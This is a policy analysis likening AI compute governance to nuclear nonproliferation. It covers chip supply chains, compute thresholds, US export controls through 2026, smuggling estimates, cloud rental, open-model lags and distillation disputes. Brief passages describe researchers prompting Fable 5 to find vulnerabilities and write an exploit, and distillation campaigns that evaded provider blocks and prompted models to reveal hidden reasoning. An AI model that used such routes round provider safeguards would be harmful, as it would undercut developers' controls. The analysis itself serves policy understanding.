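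Design is the most open stage. To compare chips, analysts convert their computing power into "H100-equivalents", named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. On that measure, Nvidia supplied 65.5 percent of the AI computing power shipped by the five largest designers in the last quarter of 2025, according to the data-graphics site Voronoi. Google supplied about 22 percent, AMD and Amazon about 5 percent each, and China's Huawei about 3 percent. Tom's Hardware estimates that Chinese AI chips are five to ten years behind those of Nvidia and AMD. Google's success shows that a rich company can design its own chips instead of relying on Nvidia's, but it is harder to avoid relying on TSMC, which manufactures chips for Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon.

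### Which stage is the enrichment plant?

Hendrycks and colleagues would treat AI chips like enriched uranium. Sastry and colleagues offer a comparison that fits better, likening a chip to a centrifuge, a data centre to an enrichment plant and training to enrichment. The trained model is then the counterpart of enriched uranium, and ASML and TSMC are closer to the factories that make centrifuge parts.

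In the nuclear case, enrichment is both the hardest step and the most sensitive one. In AI, the hardest step is making the chips, which almost no one can do, but the dangerous capability appears later, when another company trains a model on them. A government can therefore intervene before training begins by deciding who may buy chips, but it then has to track them for years after the sale.

Chip controls have more in common with the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export lists than with the IAEA's accounts of nuclear material. The AI supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Belfield notes that each dual-use item on the group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. The firms at the most concentrated steps are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a small group of governments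 could run the controls.

### How many chips does a large training run need?

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold the US government set in 2023 for extra scrutiny. An H100 can in theory perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision long common in training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so assume each delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

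10²⁶ FLOP ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ÷ 7.8 million seconds in 90 days ≈ 32,000 chips

Those chips would fill 4,000 eight-chip servers. The servers would draw about 41 megawatts, excluding cooling and networking, at the 10.2 kilowatts per server that Sastry and colleagues cite. The IAEA's significant quantity for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235, would fit in a large water bottle. A smuggler could carry the uranium in a bag, but would need a fleet of lorries to move the servers and a site with the power supply of a small town to run them.

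The chips are conspicuous as a group but make up a tiny share of the world's supply. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025. The imagined run would use one in 500 of them. In late 2025, the five largest chip designers were shipping that many about every 16 hours. Even Huawei's 3 percent share would, in theory, be enough for four such runs at once.

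The table compares chips and fissile material more generally. Its figure for chip output is shipments from the last quarter of 2025, scaled up to a full year.

| | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Annual output | Tonnes, mostly plutonium from civilian plants | About 18 million H100-equivalents |
| Lifetime | Plutonium-239 takes 24,000 years to lose half its atoms; uranium-235 takes 700 million | Several years, and less at the frontier |
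| Does use consume it? | Yes | No; the same chips can start another run the next day |
| Ordinary civilian demand | Small; most power reactors use low-enriched uranium | Very large; most AI compute runs products for customers |
| Ease of detection | Emits radiation, and processing leaves telltale particles | A big data centre is easy to spot; a crate of chips is not |
| Ease of substitution | Very hard; few isotopes will sustain an explosive chain reaction | Partial; older, gaming or Chinese chips can do the same sums at greater cost |
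| Is a small quantity dangerous? | Yes; a few kilograms can make a bomb | Too small for training, but a few dozen chips can run a finished model |

Chips become obsolete quickly, which helps a control regime. Belfield points out that a country can't evade chip controls by stockpiling, because newer generations soon outperform the chips it has stored. Plutonium hidden in 1970, by contrast, could still be used in a bomb today.

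Civilian demand makes chips harder to control than fissile material. Officials can treat almost any unexplained purchase of highly enriched uranium as suspicious, whereas a company that orders 32,000 AI chips is probably doing ordinary business.

### Can compute have a "significant quantity"?

A regulator could define a significant quantity of compute as 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, but that measures work rather than a stock of material. A developer could do that much work with 8,000 chips in about a year, or with 100,000 in 29 days. An inspector who found 8,000 chips would also need to know what they had been running and for how long.

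Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. Producing 25 kg of uranium-235 at 90 percent enrichment from natural uranium takes roughly 5,400 units, which would take about 6,000 centrifuges of the early type Iran installed at Natanz a year. Governments use such figures to calculate a country's "breakout time", the shortest time it would need to enrich enough uranium for one weapon. Breakout time applies to AI more naturally than the significant quantity does, because it measures how quickly a given number of machines could produce a given amount.

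US President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and any single data centre whose linked chips could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. The 32,000 chips in the example can perform about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, or twice that at lower precision, so their owner would not have had to report them, even though they could reach the training threshold in three months. The developer would have had to declare the training run, but the government would have had no separate record of the cluster to check that declaration against. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

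A deeper problem is that physics does not fix the compute threshold. The mass of uranium-235 needed to sustain a chain reaction will be the same in fifty years. Sastry and colleagues call training compute only a rough proxy for what a model can do, and warn that inexpensive improvements after training might change its abilities considerably.

Regulators also have two reasons for setting a threshold, one of which favors raising it over time and the other lowering it. Belfield wants the threshold to rise so that it always covers only the few largest models. That makes sense if the danger lies in the newest and least understood models, as holders of the successor view tend to think. But if the danger is a particular skill, such as guiding someone through making a pathogen, the threshold should fall as developers learn to produce that skill with less compute. A regime meant to address both dangers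 would need two thresholds, and the lower one would eventually cover many ordinary companies.

Chips would be easier to account for than nuclear material in one respect. They are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, so an honest owner can count them exactly, whereas plutonium powder sticks to the inside of pipes. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so auditors could cover most of it by visiting those five companies. The remaining 29 percent would still be enough for well over a hundred clusters of 32,000 chips.

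The accounts would have to be very accurate, though. A 1 percent error in a count of 16 million chips is 160,000 chips, enough for five training runs. Outsiders' estimates are much less accurate than that. Most of those in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have an uncertainty range that spans a factor of about two. A regime would need the manufacturers' own records and some way to find chips that are no longer accounted for, since smugglers have already shown they can divert chips.

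### The dispute over excludability

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, argue in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that AI has no excludable input comparable to plutonium or enriched uranium. They describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something outsiders can't get elsewhere. Chips come closest, but smugglers have moved advanced ones into China, and Horowitz and Kahn expect Chinese firms to catch up eventually. They add that slightly less advanced expertise is already spreading fast and is good enough for many purposes.

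Many countries have uranium ore but lack the means to enrich it, so their contrast is partly overdrawn when they write that nuclear technology depends on "finite, geographically concentrated raw materials". Pakistan gained the ability to enrich uranium with centrifuge designs taken from the Netherlands. Countries could therefore never be completely prevented from obtaining fissile material either, and its scarcity, like that of advanced chips, came from the difficulty of building the machinery. A chokepoint that lasts fifteen years is still useful if governments act during that time.

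Horowitz and Kahn's argument about incentives is stronger. Export controls encourage buyers to find substitutes, and the commercial reward for a substitute AI chip is enormous. Companies never had a comparable market for new ways to make bomb material. Belfield takes the industry's high profits as evidence that it is hard to enter, since rivals have tried and failed to compete them away. But those profits will keep rivals trying, and China's government has reason to fund the attempt even at a loss.

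Developers might also manage with worse hardware. Sastry and colleagues warn that gaming chips, which US controls largely exempted, are becoming powerful enough for uses the controls were meant to prevent. In 2022 the company Together trained a model called GPT-JT on a mixture of chips connected by slow internet links. GPT-JT was small, so its training doesn't show that anyone could train a frontier model that way. If someone could, it would be harder to withhold chips from developers and to find their data centres.

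The best reply to the critics is that making a frontier model is a physical process, even though the result is software. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) rejects most of the nuclear analogy but accepts this part. A bomb and a large model both need finite physical inputs, so governments can limit who makes them. Klyman and Piliero write that stopping a finished model from spreading or being misused would be "next to impossible". Governments can therefore exclude people from building models much more easily than from using them.

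How well chip controls work also depends on whom a government wants to exclude. A terrorist group or a poor, isolated state has no prospect of making advanced chips, and it would struggle to buy, power and hide 32,000 of them. China already makes AI chips in quantity, so controls can only slow it down. Controls therefore work best against the "rogue actors" whom Hendrycks and colleagues want to stop. But these actors also have the least reason to train a frontier model, because they could run someone else's on a few dozen chips.

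## Export controls on AI chips, 2022 to 2026

The United States has restricted exports of AI chips, mainly to China, since October 2022. These controls are the closest anyone has come to testing the nuclear template on AI. The US government has rewritten the rules nearly every year, so it is hard to attribute any result to one version of them.

### How a chip control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security, a branch of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. Its officials first have to define which chips they mean. Their main yardstick is total processing performance, or TPP:

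TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. That is more than three times 4,800, the bureau's main threshold since 2023.

A company needs a licence to send a chip above the threshold to a restricted country or customer. The bureau announces in advance how it will treat applications. Under a "presumption of denial" the exporter should expect a refusal, while under "case-by-case review" officials weigh each application. The government can therefore loosen a control a great deal by changing how it reviews applications, even if the threshold stays the same.

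Most of these chips come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, where American export law does not normally apply. The foreign direct product rule extends that law to goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or machines, and nearly every advanced chip factory uses some. In December 2024 the bureau brought more foreign-made goods under its jurisdiction and added controls on high-bandwidth memory, according to the law firm Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

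Exporters must also check who will use the chips and who owns that user. The bureau publishes an Entity List of organisations subject to special licence requirements, but it relies heavily on sellers to spot suspicious customers. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) cites assessments by Congress's audit office that the bureau is already overstretched policing hardware exports alone.

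### Four years of revisions

The rule of 7 October 2022 covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Its chip threshold combined processing power with the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that had slower links and much the same processing power. In October 2023 the bureau dropped link speed from the test, so the rule covered those versions too. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had less processing power but kept fast memory. China imported almost $18 billion worth before Washington required a licence in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Washington lifted that restriction in July. Nuclear suppliers did not have this problem with their material, because uranium-235 cannot be redesigned to fall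 just below a limit.

In its last days the Biden administration tried something much closer to a worldwide regime. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy chips with few limits, and countries under an American arms embargo could buy almost none. Every other country, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, faced a cap. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) puts it at 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, enough for one 32,000-chip training cluster but not two. A country could raise its cap to up to double that amount by adopting American-style controls, but it could not move into the top tier. The rule, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, also introduced a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models.

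The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In December it decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, and a month later it set the terms in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second moved from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. That includes the H200, which calculates as fast as an H100 but has better memory, and excludes Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. An exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

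- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received;
- the sale will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them;
- the buyer will screen its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely;
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test the chips before they leave.

The volume cap lets China buy more chips as American purchases rise, whereas the IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kg regardless of how much anyone else owns. The cap therefore maintains a ratio between the two countries' purchases without setting an absolute limit on either. Some researchers calculated that it would let Chinese companies buy just under a million H200s, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). Each chip would pass through the United States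 so that Washington could collect a 25 percent tariff.

Withdrawing the Diffusion Rule had meanwhile left an apparent gap in the law. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to supply AI chips to any company headquartered in China, even if it operated elsewhere. The Diffusion Rule had folded that requirement into a worldwide one, so when the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped enforcing the rule, exporters asked whether the earlier requirement still applied. A year later, on 31 May 2026, the bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) stated that it did. Data centre operators acting in good faith could keep using the chips they had "until further notice".

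The latest revision, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It restricts the supply of advanced chips to data centres anywhere that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government saw a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with American headquarters are exempt from the five-country requirement if the exporter files reports. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt from the data centre control. The revision also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule.

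"Significant" here means more than 12 million TPP at one data centre or a linked group, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In H100s that is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

If 32,000 H100s can finish a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 90 days, 760 would need more than ten years at the same rate per chip. The threshold is therefore far below what frontier training requires, and it will also cover customers who only run models or fine-tune existing ones. The requirement also applies to changes of use after the sale. Existing providers have 90 days to get a licence.

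### How many chips leaked

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips directly. The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 domestic listings for controlled chips. Sellers' claims about their stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Using press reports on the number of sellers and the size of their deals, it estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024.

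Epoch AI later estimated the total in two ways. For exports, its researchers counted the chips that indictments and journalists said had been diverted, then adjusted the count down for false or exaggerated allegations and up for undetected cases. This gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. For the Chinese market, they multiplied the number of sellers by the volume each handled and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, which gave about 700,000. Their combined estimate appears below with two others.

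| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because both later estimates are partly based on the CNAS one. The largest uncertainty in Epoch AI's own method is the share of smuggling that becomes known, which its researchers assumed to be between 10 and 80 percent, partly from evidence on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The allegations they could list totaled nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, about nine-tenths of them from two cases involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean company Megaspeed.

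Customs records provide a separate check. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Countries' trade figures often disagree, but rarely by a factor of six, and one side has reason to hide these shipments.

If the central estimate of 660,000 is right, smugglers supplied about a third of the computing power inside China, though this was only about 3 percent of the world's stock. The smuggled computing power would be enough for about twenty clusters of 32,000 H100s.

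### The Megaspeed audit

Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed is an example of chip accounting in practice. Megaspeed bought Nvidia servers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia. From 2023 to November 2025 it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 chips.

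136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 chips unaccounted for

Most of the missing chips seem to have been Blackwells, so Epoch AI counts them as about 111,000 H100-equivalents, enough for three large training clusters. This is comparable to nuclear inspectors losing track of several "significant quantities" at one customer, each roughly the amount of material needed to make a bomb.

Chips that an audit did not find were not necessarily smuggled. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, though it has not said how many it found there. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. But Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg's investigation in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, reports that Nvidia told Washington about visits to eight data centre operators, two of which denied having any of Megaspeed's equipment. By Nvidia's account,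 its sales to Megaspeed ended in June 2025, but trade records from Malaysia list at least 17,544 Nvidia GB300s among Megaspeed's imports that November. The US Department of Justice is leading a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

Nvidia had counted chips that it had sold itself, and it had a commercial interest in the result. The IAEA has many weaknesses, but it has no commercial interest in what its inspectors find.

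The Supermicro case suggests that simple checks could catch some diversion. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the company with smuggling AI servers to China, and a Bangkok firm reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of them. Grunewald points out that those servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, when all of Thailand had only a few hundred. In most of the cases he reviews, a little-known company ordered far more chips than its business could explain. Officials in the buyer's country can also help. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers.

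### Renting instead of buying

Until November 2026 a Chinese company could usually get the same computing power legally by renting it abroad. According to Tan, the Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access to 15,000, and Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

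The total compute that Chinese firms rent is even less certain than the smuggling figures. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King 2026) estimated it at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is roughly all the compute available to rent worldwide, excluding what American AI laboratories use, so it is the most that Chinese firms could conceivably have rented. The lower figure comes from reported deals, and King thinks the truth is probably close to it. Analysts at ChinaTalk estimated about a million.

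These figures are reasonably consistent with broader counts. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total at 2.7 million H100-equivalents based on chip supply, including smuggled and rented chips, and 2.8 million based on the work that China's AI industry does. Grunewald concludes that smuggling and remote access together probably account for almost half of China's AI compute. Much of the computing power that the controls were supposed to deny China reached its companies anyway, a good part of it legally.

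Renting AI chips through the cloud resembles an arrangement that governments have long treated as a solution to nuclear proliferation. A country that wants reactor fuel can pay a foreign plant to enrich its uranium, so it doesn't need its own centrifuges. The supplier keeps the dangerous equipment and can end the service. A cloud provider can also cut off a customer, and Tan notes that American intelligence agencies might learn something about Chinese AI from companies that use American clouds. The comparison is weaker on monitoring, because an enrichment plant's operator knows exactly what the plant is producing, whereas cloud providers generally say they do not look at what their customers compute.

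Tan also argues that Washington can restrict cloud access only once, so it might do better to save the threat for a more dangerous moment. The government has now used that threat, and whether it did so too early depends largely on how soon China can do without American chips.

### What China can make for itself

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is producing many more than Western analysts expected. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* treated 800,000 chips in 2025 as a very aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimate. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about that many, and expects 1.5 million in 2026. But Huawei's best chip has roughly half the performance of an H100, and Nvidia's output has grown too. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 production will equal 880,000 H100s, under 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. The Council had projected 4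 percent for 2026, but assumed more Huawei chips than Epoch AI now expects.

Memory is Huawei's biggest constraint. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of Huawei's 2026 chips will use high-bandwidth memory that it stockpiled from foreign suppliers or obtained through smugglers, and that half will use slower memory. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Controls on memory and chipmaking machines may therefore have been more effective than the better-known controls on finished chips. Smuggled memory, unlike a smuggled server, cannot be used until a plant packages it with a processor.

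Chinese developers also say that the chip shortage limits them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. In December 2025, DeepSeek's engineers attributed their V3.2 model's narrower knowledge of the world to its smaller training run. Developers might exaggerate the shortage because it makes their results look more impressive, but Chinese buyers have also paid high prices for banned hardware. Epoch AI reports that smuggled servers can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price.

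Critics say the controls will end China's need for American suppliers sooner. Demand has shifted toward Chinese chips. Nvidia supplied about 90 percent of China's AI compute before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). Beijing has pressed companies to buy Chinese chips, and it restricted imports of the H20 after Washington allowed its export again. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China under the new licences, a small fraction of the volume cap.

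That history also counts against the idea that selling China more chips would keep it dependent on them. When Washington allowed sales to resume, Beijing partly restricted purchases. China had been subsidising its chip industry for years before 2022 and would have continued without the controls. The controls have probably made that effort more urgent and more profitable, but they have also denied the industry the memory and machines it most needs. So far the denial seems to have had the larger effect, since demand for Chinese chips has grown much faster than China's ability to make good ones. That could change in the 2030s if China's own lithography and memory catch up.

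### Compared with the Nuclear Suppliers Group

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has 48 member governments and decides by consensus. The United States needs far less agreement to control chip exports, because few firms make advanced chips and its foreign direct product rule covers factories in other countries. It still depends on allied governments to enforce limits on their own chipmaking machines and to investigate diversion on their territory.

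The nuclear suppliers had more of a common purpose. The Soviet Union helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group during the Cold War, since neither superpower wanted more countries to have the bomb. China joined in 2004. China would be the natural second partner in controlling AI chips, but it is the target of the controls. It can also retaliate. When the United States extended its controls to more Chinese-owned subsidiaries in 2025, Beijing restricted exports of rare earths, which American arms makers need for magnets. The two governments then suspended both measures for a year.

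The Nuclear Suppliers Group has not always been consistent either. In 2008 it exempted India from its main export condition, although the group was created in response to India's 1974 nuclear test. But its guidelines changed slowly, so reactor exporters could plan around them. By contrast, Washington restricted exports of the H20 chip to China and then allowed them again within three months. In under two years, the rules for buyers in Malaysia went from a national cap that never took effect to no cap, and then to a licence requirement.

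In the long run, the most important difference may be what compliant buyers receive. A country that accepts nuclear safeguards gets a treaty right to peaceful nuclear energy and a claim on suppliers' help. The Diffusion Rule offered a weaker version of that bargain by giving a larger allowance to countries that adopted American controls. The November 2026 rule applies even to Malaysian companies that have never diverted a chip, but it exempts American companies in Malaysia if the exporter reports the sale. In its summary of the rule, the bureau threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing, but mentions no reward for countries that stop it.

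### Safety or advantage?

American officials have given both reasons. In the November 2026 rule they warned that advanced computing could help hostile states develop weapons of mass destruction and carry out cyberattacks, fears that many advocates of nonproliferation share. In the January 2026 rule they cited the need to maintain America's "technological superiority". The conditions they attached to H200 sales fit the second aim better. An exporter must show that American customers will not wait longer for their chips, but none of the bureau's conditions covers how the buyer will keep its models under control. The government also offered a rival up to a million H200s, subject to a 25 percent tariff, which it would be unlikely to do if it regarded the chips as fissile material.

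Someone with the successor view could still support the controls. The controls limit the number of companies able to train frontier models, and a wide American lead might give the leading companies room to slow down when a system looked dangerous. The second benefit depends on those companies slowing down, which no export rule requires.

The motive for the controls also affects how far they could grow into an international regime. Beijing can reasonably read a cap tied to American purchases as a plan to keep China permanently behind. The NPT was unequal too, but it favored both of the strongest powers. A chip regime meant to prevent loss of control over AI would need China to help run it, and China would want limits that applied to American laboratories too.

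## Controlling models that can be copied

Chip controls limit training much more than they limit the use of finished models, because anyone who gets the weights can skip the expensive step of training. A bomb design doesn't let anyone skip the expensive step of producing fissile material. In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb from public sources. They had a credible design within three years, but nobody could have made a working bomb from it without plutonium.

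Running a large model still takes some hardware. In the summer of 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual learned numbers), according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. If each parameter takes up one byte, and an H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, then

2.8 trillion bytes ÷ 80 billion bytes per chip = 35 chips

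Five eight-chip servers, or 40 chips, would hold the model with a little room to spare, whereas a 90-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 32,000 chips. Some smaller models fit on a single consumer graphics chip, and these match frontier performance within a year or less, according to a 2025 finding listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Chips still limit scale, since an attacker would need a large data centre to run a hundred thousand AI agents at once.

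### Four ways a capability spreads

A developer can publish a model's weights, or someone can steal them. A rival can also train its own model on the original's answers (distillation) or build a similar one from published methods. Chip controls affect these ways of copying a model very differently.

| Route | What the recipient gets | What chip controls can do |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | The finished model | Limit how many copies run at once |
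| Theft of weights | The finished model | Limit how many copies run at once |
| Distillation | A stronger model's answers, to learn from | Make it harder to train the model that learns from them |
| Published methods | Instructions | Make it harder to carry out the full training run |

Chinese developers have made the last route easier for others. With some exceptions, they have openly published details of their models, according to *Two Loops* (2026), a report by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China. The report leaves open whether they prefer openness or adopted it because they were short of chips.

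Of the ways a model can spread, theft is the hardest to measure. A nuclear plant can detect missing plutonium by checking its stock against its records, but a thief who copies weights leaves the originals in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. Sharing weights with a limited group is also risky. In 2023 Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly online.

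### How far open models trail closed ones

For anyone who can't steal a frontier model, the best substitute is usually the best open-weight one. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It scores models on an index that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

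The word "significantly" makes the estimate generous to open models. Because the scores are uncertain, the researchers recalculated them many times from resampled test results and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. If they had required a higher central score, the gap would have been six months. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6, which was above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025).

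The measured gap also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put it at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own estimate was three to six months, according to Lawfare.

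Skill at hacking is more relevant to nonproliferation than average ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July, measured this skill. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.AI, matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. The institute had found gaps of 6 to 10 months during most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on its own cyber index. The two organisations used different tests, so their figures don't show whether the gap has widened since July.

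All these estimates compare models that are public or at least publicly known. Leading companies sometimes hold back their strongest systems, so the full gap is probably larger. This matters most on the successor view, because outsiders may never have tested the systems most likely to escape control.

### The dispute over distillation

A company can distil a rival's model without access to its weights. It sends the model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers.

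On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of doing this to American models on an industrial scale. The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies alleged that DeepSeek had run organised campaigns against four families of American models since late 2024, that Moonshot had taken millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT, and that Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026.

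The agencies also said the companies gained access by opening fraudulent accounts, sharing single accounts across many addresses, and buying access from resellers that hid where requests came from. When a provider blocked one route, the companies' systems automatically switched to another. Some prompts asked a model that had already given an answer to write out its reasoning, which providers normally hide.

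The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", a weaker claim than that Beijing directed them. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* paraphrases the agencies as accepting that distillation is "a legitimate and useful technique". Developers use it routinely on their own models. Johnson pointed out in CyberScoop that American AI companies also face lawsuits from artists, authors and publishers who accuse them of training on copyrighted work without permission.

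The larger disagreement is about how much distillation contributes to Chinese models. The agencies called it "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the six companies build models. They added that DeepSeek's famous $5.6 million training cost leaves out the cost of the data it took. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, published by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, also treats distillation as important, but it credits Chinese developers with world-class researchers, substantial compute and strong models of their own. On that account, distillation mainly shortens the last and most expensive stage, when a developer turns a capable base model into a useful coder or agent.

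The quantities fit Sequoia's account better. Developers train base models on trillions of tokens, so the billions that Z.AI allegedly took would be a tiny part of the training data, though a valuable one if they taught a model how to reason through hard problems. The dates also weaken the strongest claims. The Trump administration has said Moonshot distilled Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable model, according to TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems*. But the public could use Fable 5 for only about 18 days before K3 came out on 16 July. Moonshot might have refined K3 with Fable's answers in that time, but it could hardly have built a model of that size from them.

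Distillation weakens chip controls even when it contributes only modestly, because a developer that learns from a stronger model needs less trial and error, and so less compute. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and found Chinese organisations using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways to offset the chip restrictions. But distillation requires access to a stronger model, and that model's owner can cut it off.

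### Eighteen days of controls on Fable 5

The US government tested that power in June 2026. On 9 June the American developer Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Amazon researchers then prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce had often used such letters for chips and chipmaking equipment, according to Just Security. This one required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreign nationals who were in the United States or worked for Anthropic.

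Anthropic received the order at 5.21 p.m. and had to comply at once. It could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying this standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

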